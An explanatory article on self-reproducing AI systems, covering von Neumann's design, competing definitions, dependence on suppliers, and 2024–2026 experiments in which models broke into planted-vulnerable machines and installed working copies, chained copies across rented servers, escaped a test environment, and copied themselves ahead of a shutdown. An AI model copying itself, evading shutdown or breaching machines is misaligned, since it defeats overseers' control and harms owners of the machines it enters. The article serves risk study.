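# Self-reproducing AI systems and the dependence of machine-built successors on their makers

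## The question and the background it needs

A self-reproducing AI system is a program, built around an AI model, that can set up other running systems like itself without a person doing the work. The idea of a machine that makes machines is older than AI. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a hypothetical device that picks components out of a stockroom, assembles them into a second device, and then copies its own instruction tape into the new one. Two developments have since made the idea practical. AI models are files, which are easy to copy, and AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building new AI systems. Together, copying and rebuilding could produce a lineage, meaning a parent system, its copies and altered versions, and their descendants.

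Von Neumann assumed the stockroom of parts would be there. For a real lineage, it matters what the descendants would still need and who would supply it. An AI system in 2026 needs electricity, chips it did not make, and usually an account that somebody pays for. Anyone who can grant or withhold such an input is a supplier, and the system's need for it is a dependence. If the system's offspring need the same inputs, the supplier has power over them too. It is an open question whether this power would in fact extend to the offspring, whether it would protect society or endanger it, and who would hold it.

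Living things, like machines, need things from outside. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a study of how text-producing models can reproduce, points out that no known organism builds itself from scratch. Viruses rely on a host's entire metabolism, and humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Such a need gives someone power only if they can withhold what is needed. A cloud company can do so by closing an account, but nobody can withhold sunlight from the world's plants.

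### What a running AI system consists of

The core of a chatbot or coding agent is a model made up of learned numbers called weights. A small model may have a few billion of them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) puts some of the largest at perhaps more than 5 trillion. The weights are stored in a file and do nothing by themselves. Another program, the inference runtime, loads them into memory and runs incoming text through them, producing the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Running a trained model this way is called inference. It needs processors, enough memory to hold the weights, and power for as long as it goes on.

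A model on its own only returns text. A scaffold lets it act. This is the program around the model that gives it instructions, connects its output to tools such as a command line, and keeps notes between steps. Many researchers call it the harness.

Researchers who test whether AI systems can copy themselves divide those systems into nearly the same parts. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, counts weights, inference runtime and agent harness as the full set in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists model weights, application code and runtime environment. Both lists include only software, but a copy also needs processors, whose owners generally want customers who can pay and be identified. The test tasks in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's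 AI Security Institute (UK AISI), require an agent to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, complete simulated email and text-message verification, and pass a simple customer-identity check.

### What a copy costs

Training a model is expensive in a way that copying it is not, and Hintze's figures for a very small model show how wide the gap is. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic operations in a training run at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest member of a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 0.6 billion weights and learned from about 36 trillion tokens. That gives

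6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations,

which Hintze calls far more than a hobbyist or a small research group could spend on one offspring. A single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, would need roughly ten years for it at 40 per cent of its rated speed. The finished weights, at two bytes each, fill about 1.2 gigabytes, and an ordinary home connection moves that in a couple of minutes.

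An intermediate option is for a parent model to teach a child, which Hintze also measured. The child started from random weights and learned to match its parent's predictions on text that the parent had generated. After 2 billion tokens, which takes about two days on an H200 and costs $100 to $200 in rental, the child had recovered roughly a third of its parent's lead over chance on a set of benchmarks, whereas a file copy keeps all of it. The best-fitting curve levels off at around 41 per cent, but a straight line fits the results equally well, so it is hard to say how much longer training would help.

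Whoever trains a capable model pays nearly the whole expense of making it, and pays it only once. Copying the model afterward costs only as much as transferring it. But each copy needs its own processors and power for as long as it runs, and most of the questions about dependence arise from that need.

### One file on a second server

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. It has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. An engineer might copy the file to a second server in a quarter of an hour over a fast data-centre link, but the copy would do nothing by itself, because the server would still lack most of the parts of a working system.

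| Still missing | What it is for | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference runtime | Loads the weights and computes output | Software developers, often free of charge |
| Processors and about a terabyte of memory | Hold and run the model | Chip makers, then a cloud company or the server's owner |
| Electricity and cooling | Keep the processors running | A power utility and a data centre |
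| Scaffold | Gives the model tools and lets it act | The developing company or a user |
| Notes and instructions | Let the copy carry on the first system's work | The first system or its operator |
| Network access and passwords | Reach other machines and services | Network providers and the owners of those services |
| An account or money | Pays for the rest | A customer, or an agent with access to funds |

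A person with a credit card can get most of this in an afternoon. For software acting alone, processors and memory seem to be the hardest to get. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published tests in which GLM-5.2 spread software across small emulated devices. The devices could not hold GLM-5.2, so it stayed on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them, according to Tom's Hardware. Small machines can run a larger model together, but slowly. When Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 cheap television boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens a second.

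Copying can also be noticed even when it takes few resources. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

### Instances, copies and successors

Discussions of self-replicating AI often conflate three acts that differ in what they produce and in who can stop the result. The most ordinary is starting another instance, where a company that already runs a model begins another session of it on hardware the company controls. This happens whenever someone opens a new chat or an agent hands part of a task to helpers. The weights stay on that hardware, one loaded set can serve many instances at once, and the company can end every session.

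Running the same weights and scaffold on a second machine creates a copy of the system, whoever owns the machine. But if the machine belongs to somebody else, the first company does not control the hardware and cannot switch it off.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, shows how easily people could mistake an AI system's break-in for self-replication. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. An agent can run code on a distant server without copying itself there, because it can send commands while its own weights stay in the company's data centre. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses the attack as his running example and distinguishes break-ins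 to other people's machines and breakouts from test environments, which have already happened, from "full escape", which remains hypothetical.

A successor differs from its parent. To build one, an AI system might rewrite its scaffold, train a copy of its weights further on new examples (fine-tuning), or design and train a new model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, means the last of these when he argues in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement.

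As Hintze notes, an exact copy of the weight file carries no variation, so a lineage that only copies itself cannot evolve. A lineage that builds successors without spreading them might be no more than a series of new models inside one company's data centre. A lineage needs both copying and modification if its members are to differ from one another and run in many places.

Some experiments fit none of these descriptions. Palisade also had Claude Opus 4.6 install the weights of a Qwen model on other machines, so Claude reproduced another model rather than itself.

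### Which maker?

The word "maker" is equally ambiguous. An AI agent might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, and start the result on a rented server. Humanity made this successor in the broad sense that people wrote most of the text it was trained on and still manufacture the chips and run the power stations. The company that trained the original weights made it in a narrower sense, but can no longer withhold those weights because it has published them. The agent also made the successor by choosing the new training examples and writing the scaffold, and it holds the login to the server.

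So the successor may need nothing more from the company. It would stop if its parent cancelled the server and it had nowhere else to run, and it could not last long without the human economy. In this case, machines depend on their makers if "makers" means humanity or the parent machine, but not if it means the company. A closed model that runs only in its developer's data centres would depend much more on the company, which controls both the weights and the hardware.

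A machine-built successor can depend on a parent machine as well as on a power grid. In Hintze's teaching experiment, the child's general knowledge came only from text that its parent generated. Without a running parent, the child would have had nothing to learn from.

### Two opposite worries

One worry is that the descendants stay dependent, because whoever controls an input they need could gain power over the people who use them. If firms and public services come to rely on a lineage that only one company can run or repair, that company could raise its prices, alter how the systems behave, or cut off a customer it dislikes. A government with authority over the company could use the same power. A parent machine that controls the accounts its successors run on could conceivably use it too.

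The other worry is that the descendants stop needing anything their human makers can withhold. Nolan explains that models of several trillion weights have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down, whereas small open-weight models can run almost anywhere and no company controls where. Once copies are running in places their creators do not know about, finding them all becomes difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His warning is a forecast about more capable systems, and nobody has observed such a swarm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked about the long run in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, "How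 do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

These worries conflict. If a company publishes its model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off and loses much of its hold over the people who use it. It keeps both powers if the weights stay on its own servers. Dependence leaves somebody able to stop the machines, but that somebody may abuse the position. Whether dependence is good or bad therefore depends on which maker is the supplier and whether anyone can hold that supplier to account.

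### Where things stand in late 2026

AI systems have copied themselves in laboratories. In Palisade's tests, open-weight models copied their full software to new machines, and the copies then did the same. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a university prototype that runs its model on the processors of the machines it reaches. AI also does a growing part of AI development. Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic was merging as of May 2026, although the company says in eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* that humans still drive the work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark gave odds of more than 60 per cent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

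No self-sustaining population of AI copies is publicly known. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes two Anthropic researchers who wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." When outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary raised the possibility that a superintelligence was responsible. Microsoft blamed a network-capacity problem and JPMorgan Chase a software bug, while investigators linked the aviation authority's disruption to a router installation. IBTimes UK found no official or company that had reported evidence of malicious activity.

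## When a machine counts as reproducing itself

Some researchers report that AI systems already copy themselves, while others say no full replicator exists yet. Both can be right because they mean different things by replication. Von Neumann gave the oldest careful account of what a machine needs to reproduce. He was trying to explain why the machines people build seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living things have offspring as complex as they are and, over many generations, more complex ones.

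### A description used twice

Suppose a machine must build a copy of itself from a plan it carries. A complete plan would have to show the whole machine, including the plan itself. It would therefore contain a second plan, which would contain a third, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's way out was to leave the plan out of the plan. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out his design as three working parts and a tape:

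- The constructor, A, builds any machine that a tape describes, using loose parts from its surroundings.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes A and B act in the right order.
- The tape, written φ(A+B+C), describes A, B and C but does not describe itself.

To reproduce the whole machine, C first has B make two copies of the tape. C then gives one copy to A, which uses it up while assembling a new A, B and C. C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The parent keeps its original tape, and the offspring has everything the parent had, so either can now reproduce.

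A follows the tape as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. The regress never starts, because B copies the tape directly and doesn't need a description of it. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, translating it to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells, though von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The same trick lets a program print its own source code. Programmers call such a program a quine, and Zhang and colleagues give one in the language Python:

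```
c: str = 'c: str = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is the description. The last command uses it as a template and fills the gap marked %r with the same text, quotation marks included, so the output is the whole line again.

Hintze applied the scheme to a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the description, a 1,791-byte text called the genome. When run as a program, the genome defined a small new model and trained it on the genome's own text, so that the model would write out the genome when prompted with "Let there be life!" A surrounding program then ran that output, and the cycle began again. Hintze sampled 20 offspring genomes in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The others contained errors, all of them fatal. One, for example, saved the new model under a garbled file name, so the surrounding program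 did not find it.

### How much of the work is the machine's own

The "self" in "self-reproducing" is awkward because machines described this way can depend on things outside themselves. Von Neumann's machine starts from ready-made parts. Hintze's models needed another program to run them and collect their output. Even a file, which looks like the simplest case, relies on an operating system to copy it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They compare the file to a sheet of paper, which needs a photocopier.

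In *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of a history of reproducing machines, Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin conclude that no system is truly self-reproducing, because reproduction always results from a structure and its surroundings acting together. Designers can divide the work between the two in different ways. A machine that leaves most of the work to its surroundings can be very simple, but it will reproduce only where those surroundings are right. A machine that does more of the work itself has to be more complex and might reproduce in a wider range of places. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that can find and install missing software should be able to reproduce on more computers than a short script that needs its software already installed.

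If a machine counts as reproducing itself even when its surroundings do most of the copying, though, the term "self-reproducing" may cover too much. A growing crystal turns the material around it into more crystal, yet von Neumann thought nobody would be willing to call it self-reproductive. In a passage that Taylor quotes in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, he proposed requiring that a self-reproducing thing also be able to undergo mutations that its offspring inherit. That excludes crystals, but it would also exclude an AI system that copies its weight file perfectly. The requirement is therefore too strict for anyone worried about AI systems spreading, since an unwanted copy on a stranger's server is a problem whether or not it can evolve.

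It may be better to separate crystals from machines by how explicitly each carries the procedure for its own reproduction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a continuous scale that Taylor proposed in his doctoral thesis. It runs from things that carry this procedure themselves to things for which the procedure is implicit in the laws of the world around them. Von Neumann's machine belongs near the explicit end and a crystal near the implicit end.

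The same weight file could fall at different points on such a scale, depending on how it is copied. If an engineer copies it to a second server, the engineer supplies the know-how and the file is as passive as a page in a photocopier. If an agent running on those weights works out how to move the file, install the software and start the copy, much of the know-how is in the weights.

### Copying, evolving and making other things

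In their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) sort self-reproducing machines by what else they can do. A standard-replicator makes faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator makes offspring that vary and pass their variations on, so natural selection can change the line over time. A maker-replicator can also manufacture other goods to order. Its owner could pay for only one, send it somewhere remote, and let it multiply there before putting the whole population to work.

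These types can overlap, but their designers often want opposite things. People who work on maker-replicators usually see evolution as a danger that the design should prevent, because the owners might lose control of machines that develop unexpected abilities. Researchers who hope to evolve advanced AI need machines that can change in this way.

Von Neumann wanted a machine that could both evolve and make other things, so he added a fourth part, D, which does any job other than reproduction and has its own section on the tape. An error in the section for A, B or C tends to leave the offspring sterile, but an error in the section for D changes what the offspring does. Later generations inherit that change because B copies the altered tape as accurately as the original.

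An AI agent that copies its weights exactly is a standard-replicator. If it also writes software for customers, it could arguably count as a maker-replicator too. It is not an evo-replicator, because exact copies do not vary. Some simpler digital replicators can evolve, however. *Does self-replication imply evolvability? (2015)* examined self-copying programs that had arisen by chance in Avida, a simulated world of small programs. Most tolerated mutations well enough to start evolving, and many made faulty copies without any outside disturbance.

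Hintze found that a lineage can lose its ability to evolve. In one set of experiments, tiny models copied their own weights with small random changes. In 12 populations, a mutation commented out the line of code that made those changes, so it no longer ran. Models that copied themselves exactly then took over, because none of their offspring carried a fatal error.

### Definitions for AI systems

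A team at Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a definition that researchers can test. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, require an AI system to create "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device it can reach. Each part of the definition rules something out:

- **No human intervention.** A person may tell the system to replicate, as the Fudan researchers did, but the system has to make the plan and carry it out.
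- **Running.** Moving the files is not enough. The copy has to be in operation and able to take instructions.
- **Same functionality.** The copy has to do what the original does, which should include replicating.
- **Separated.** The copy has to keep going if the original stops.

The Fudan researchers' test did not fully match this definition. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy's model and agent software were running and answering queries. A copy that answers queries might still fail at the long series of steps that produced it, and the only way to find out is to have it attempt them.

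Under a stricter definition, which Hintze uses, offspring count only if they can also reproduce. In one experiment, Hintze chose the parents of each generation by how fast they reproduced. One mutant was very fast because it barely trained its offspring, and it took 99 of the 100 places for parents in the seventeenth generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the eighteenth. Counting only first-generation copies would have made this mutant look like the most successful replicator.

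The stricter requirement, that a copy must also be able to copy itself, is harder to apply fairly because a copy's chances depend on where it runs. A perfect copy on a computer with no network connection cannot spread to other machines, although the same copy elsewhere might. A fair test would therefore give each copy about the same opportunities as its parent had. Even so, it makes sense to reserve "self-replication" for a system that makes, without human help, a running copy of itself that can do the same again. Without that last condition, the term would include copying that ends after one generation.

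Other definitions add different conditions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* requires replication "without human supervision", which, taken literally, would exclude a copy made while a researcher watched but did nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the broader term "autonomous replication" when a system also earns money, acquires computing resources, and adapts to obstacles such as security measures.

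Whether an AI system counts as reproducing itself can depend on the definition. Pan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could replicate. Five months later, *The AI Risk Spectrum* judged OpenAI's GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, to be well short of autonomous replication. GPT-5 could complete software tasks of a little over two hours about half the time, while the paper's threshold was tasks that take weeks. These findings are compatible because setting up a copy on a machine that researchers have provided is much easier than finding a machine, paying for it and continuing to run on it.

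### Four hard cases

An ordinary computer virus can meet the requirement that copies make further copies, without any AI. It copies its code to a new machine, where the copy runs independently of the original and infects other machines. It does not reproduce the operating system it runs on. A virus is self-replicating software, but calling it a self-replicating AI system is not very useful for understanding AI, because it contains no model to reproduce.

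It is also debatable whether a virus that spreads only when a person opens an infected file reproduces "without human help". The Fudan definition includes this condition to require that the system do its own planning and problem-solving, so a victim's unwitting click probably should not count as help. Zhang and colleagues cite polymorphic viruses, which rewrite their own code, as an example of self-modification that does not necessarily improve anything.

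An agent that starts subagents reproduces very little of itself. Each subagent has its own instructions and perhaps some of its parent's notes, but it is normally another instance of the same model, so neither the weights nor the machine is new. If the subagent stops when its parent stops, it also fails the Fudan requirement of separation.

A designer could let subagents outlive their parent and start subagents of their own. The chain would continue for as long as the company allowed, but no subagent in it would have its own weights, so repetition alone does not make a subagent a copy of the whole system.

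The most difficult case is an agent that calls a company's model over the internet. Suppose it runs on a rented server and copies its scaffold, notes and account password to a second one. The new agent keeps working if the first server goes down. The scaffold has reproduced, but the model's weights are still on the company's servers. Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models because, if OpenAI shut down the server for a model it offers only as a remote service, the original agent and its replica would both stop.

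This line is not arbitrary, even though every replicator relies on its surroundings. A virus counts as a replicator although its host does most of the work of copying it. The scaffold is a replicator in much the same way, with the company's model as part of its surroundings, like an operating system. But the model can't be treated as surroundings for the AI system as a whole, because it held most of the know-how for planning the copying and dealing with obstacles, and it was not copied.

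The company can therefore stop every copy by cancelling one account. The copies might switch to another company's model, but they would then probably behave differently from the original and might no longer be able to do everything it could.

When a large model installs a smaller one, as GLM-5.2 did with Llama 3.1 8B in Anthropic's tests, it copies none of its own weights. It passes on at most its scaffold and instructions, so the result is a successor and not a copy. Pan and colleagues do not count installing another open-weight model as self-replication, because that model on its own cannot replicate further.

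With a suitable scaffold, the smaller model might be able to install itself on the next device. In that case the smaller model is the replicator, and the large one only installed the first copy. If the smaller model cannot install itself, the large model has to make every installation, and shutting down its server would prevent any more. Von Neumann called this kind of construction degenerative, because each machine makes something less complex than itself, and he thought machines had to exceed some minimum complexity to avoid it.

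The minimum size an AI model needs to reproduce itself seems to depend on the method of reproduction. In the Fudan tests, models with 14 billion weights copied their own files and started the copies. In Hintze's experiments, a model had to write a program that would train a new model and pass itself on, and the smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion weights.

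## What experiments show about AI systems copying themselves

The Fudan researchers gave their models a computer to copy themselves to and the tools to operate it. Researchers have since left more of the work to the models but still do some of the hardest steps themselves. The success rates they report therefore apply only to the steps they left to the models.

### From the first tests to the Fudan result

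By 2023 researchers were testing AI agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation". In a post for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe this as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control.

In December 2024 the Fudan team announced that AI had crossed a "red line". It had tested two open-weight models of about 70 billion weights, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, each in a scaffold that let it work with the computer's operating system. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's model made a separate, working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's in nine of ten. With so few trials, these rates are only rough estimates. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 24 to 76 per cent for Meta's model and 60 to 98 per cent for Alibaba's.

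The models usually began by examining the computer to learn what they consisted of and how they ran. They then wrote a plan and changed it when something went wrong. Some shut down other programs that were in the way, and some restarted the computer to clear a hardware error. In one scenario, the researchers told the model to watch for signs of a shutdown and copy itself before it was shut down. In another, they told it to make a copy that would also copy itself.

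The results drew wide press attention before they had been peer-reviewed. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* objected that the models were following orders and could not have copied themselves without the tools the researchers supplied. The first point is correct, so the tests give little evidence about whether a model would copy itself unasked. The second is weaker, because users routinely give coding agents similar tools. A more serious limit is that the models already had access to the target machine. When the same team later reached 70 per cent with a 32-billion-weight model, the agent again had direct access, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out.

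### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025, UK AISI published *RepliBench*, a set of tests that covered the missing steps. *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights from where their owner keeps them, installing the model on processors, and keeping it running there for long periods. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them.

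The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and take model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat, but that models might soon gain the missing abilities or a person might make up for them.

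The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds only once in 15 attempts on average still has an even chance of earning that credit:

1 − (14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

That is reasonable if the question is whether a model can ever do something. But to produce a running copy, a model must get every step right in the same run, which RepliBench did not test. If a job has ten steps and each independently works 90 per cent of the time, the whole job works only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

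UK AISI reported in December 2025 that scores on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to the Palisade paper. The 60 per cent figure probably does not measure a system's chance of escaping and surviving, since many of the institute's tasks cover single steps, such as opening a cloud account. Some researchers still regarded money and lasting access to servers as significant obstacles in late 2026, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian account of reporting by TechCrunch.

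### Breaking in and installing a copy

As far as the researchers knew, Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, were the first in which a model had to break into the target machine and then copy itself there. The researchers put a host and a target on an isolated network and planted one weakness in a web application on the target. They gave the agent a single prompt to break in and install a complete working model with its scaffold. They counted a run as a success if the new model answered queries.

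The four Qwen models, all open-weight, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy theirs because their developers keep the weights on company servers. Palisade had these models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The number before the first "B" in a Qwen model's name is its number of weights in billions.

| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
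|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
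| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Palisade's headline figures exclude refusals. That makes sense for measuring ability, since a model that declines a task has not shown that it would fail, but excluding them more than doubles GPT-5.4's success rate. Refusals were also not much of a barrier, because the Qwen models refused inconsistently and often went ahead if the prompt presented the same job as a contest or a safety test.

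Claude Opus 4.6 has by far the highest rate, 81 per cent, which news reports often cite. This figure measures how often Claude succeeded in installing another developer's model, Qwen, not how often it reproduced itself. Anthropic could have stopped Claude from making further installations by cutting off its access, but the Qwen copies already running would have continued because they needed only the target machine, its power supply and its network connection.

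For the Claude models, breaking into the target was easier than getting a working model onto it. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. It therefore improved mainly at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the software to run.

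The largest Qwen model also often failed after breaking in. It took control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but launched the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, in only 15. Nine of those 15 runs ended with a working copy. Palisade attributes the failures after that launch mainly to transfers timing out and agents filling their context windows, rather than to limits on the models' abilities. An agent outside a test would face the same obstacles, though, so it is debatable whether these failures should be discounted.

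Small models improved too. Qwen3.5-35B made no working copies in 25 attempts, while Qwen3.6-35B, its successor of the same size, made four in 31. Some other comparisons are less certain. Palisade says that Qwen3.5-122B exceeds Claude Opus 4, but Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in nine of 47 runs and Claude Opus 4 in two of 36, and the plausible ranges for the two rates overlap.

### Copies that make copies

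Palisade also had copies attempt the same job on new targets. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the original, 9 per cent for first-generation copies and 6 per cent for second-generation copies, again excluding refusals. The copies had the same weights as the original, and each generation faced a target with a different weakness, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the copies were worse. In most of these runs, the researchers' software restarted each copy before its turn. When the agent had to launch the next attacker itself, two of 32 runs produced a working copy.

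Palisade then tested a chain of copies outside its isolated network. The researchers rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a powerful Nvidia processor, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, installed itself there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland installed a third in India. The researchers ended the experiment after the third copy. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

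This chain meets the stricter definition of self-replication, which requires that a copy be able to copy itself. It is less clear how often such a chain would succeed. If each agent had only one attempt and succeeded a third of the time, as this model did in the isolated tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. Agents that could try again after failing would presumably succeed more often.

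The researchers also made the chain much easier to complete. They chose machines that could run the model, planted a weakness in each target, and made the next target reachable under the same name every time, so the copies never had to search the internet for a machine. Palisade regards that search as probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild, because few machines on the internet have suitable processors and fewer still are open to attack.

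### Planted weaknesses and very large files

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the work was valuable but expected the results to look far less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade concedes much of this, noting that its targets had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them.

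Palisade argues that the break-in was not the new part of its experiment. Other researchers are measuring how well AI can attack protected systems, and Palisade wanted to know what happens after an attack succeeds. This is a fair division of work, but the 33 and 81 per cent figures cannot be used to estimate success against a defended network, because both include a break-in that the researchers had made easy. The rates after a successful break-in are more useful for that purpose. Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of the 28 runs in which it took control of the target (57 per cent), and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 (83 per cent). To estimate success against a defended network, one would multiply such a rate by the chance of getting in, which Palisade did not measure, and also allow for defenders who interrupt the copying.

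O'Reilly also thought that the file transfers would expose the agent. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after each break-in would make so much "noise" that a skilled attacker would avoid it. Palisade answers that large transfers and new model servers are routine where people develop AI, and that its agents moved the files in several ways. It adds that one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to notice an intrusion. The ten-day figure is a median for intrusions in general, however, and many of those are quiet, so a defender might notice a 100-gigabyte transfer much sooner.

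The transfer would stand out on an ordinary office network, but such a network is unlikely to have processors that can run the model. A data centre built for AI has the processors and moves files of this size every day, so the transfer would be less noticeable there. Albeu quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, as saying that unauthorised self-replication may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models. If so, the systems of AI developers and cloud companies are the most worth monitoring.

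O'Reilly also said that malicious software has been copying itself between machines for decades, and that Palisade's addition was a language model doing so. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) likewise calls the threat "less novel than it seems". But ordinary malicious software works only where its author's assumptions hold, while an AI agent might be able to work out what to do on a machine that nobody had prepared it for. Anthropic tested that ability next.

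### Ovens, television boxes and borrowed intelligence

In a post published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could do without data centres and spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. These devices are numerous and often badly secured, and a replicator spread across them would have no central point where anyone could shut it off. It would have to be weight-based, meaning that it carries or downloads model weights and runs them on the machines it reaches, without using an outside AI service.

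The experiments tested the parts of such a program separately. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for many personal computers, had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and a Google AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Several of these have much more computing power than an oven. The result also does not show how often the model would succeed on any one type.

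Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. It split a 26-billion-weight model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer, or about 300 words, would take 17 minutes.

An agent has to produce a lot of text while it works out how to set up a new machine, so the delays add up. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the boxes, setting up inference would take the 26-billion-weight model 71 to 150 hours and Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start running within seconds on the kind of machine its author expected. Tom's Hardware suggests that an attacker might combine the two, using ordinary code for routine steps and the model only for unexpected problems.

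In the last experiment, the researchers created eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and deliberately left a way into each. GLM-5.2 had to spread from one device to the next, leaving a working model on each. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

In these trials, GLM-5.2 stayed on its separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, so it did not copy itself. The other open-weight models Anthropic tested could not complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them, even though they could ask a larger model for help. Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic has shown two components of a possible AI worm, but not a small model spreading itself across household devices.

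Only models too big for the devices could do the whole job. According to Zhou and Freeman, models of 30 billion weights or fewer can complete many of the steps but make mistakes when putting them together.

Another result suggests that a small model could narrow this gap without any change to its weights. Anthropic let instances of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for later instances, and by the fifth generation the success rate had risen from 45 to 84 per cent, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. A lineage might therefore get better at spreading even if every copy of the weights is exact, provided that the notes are accurate and reach the next copy.

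### A forecast for small models

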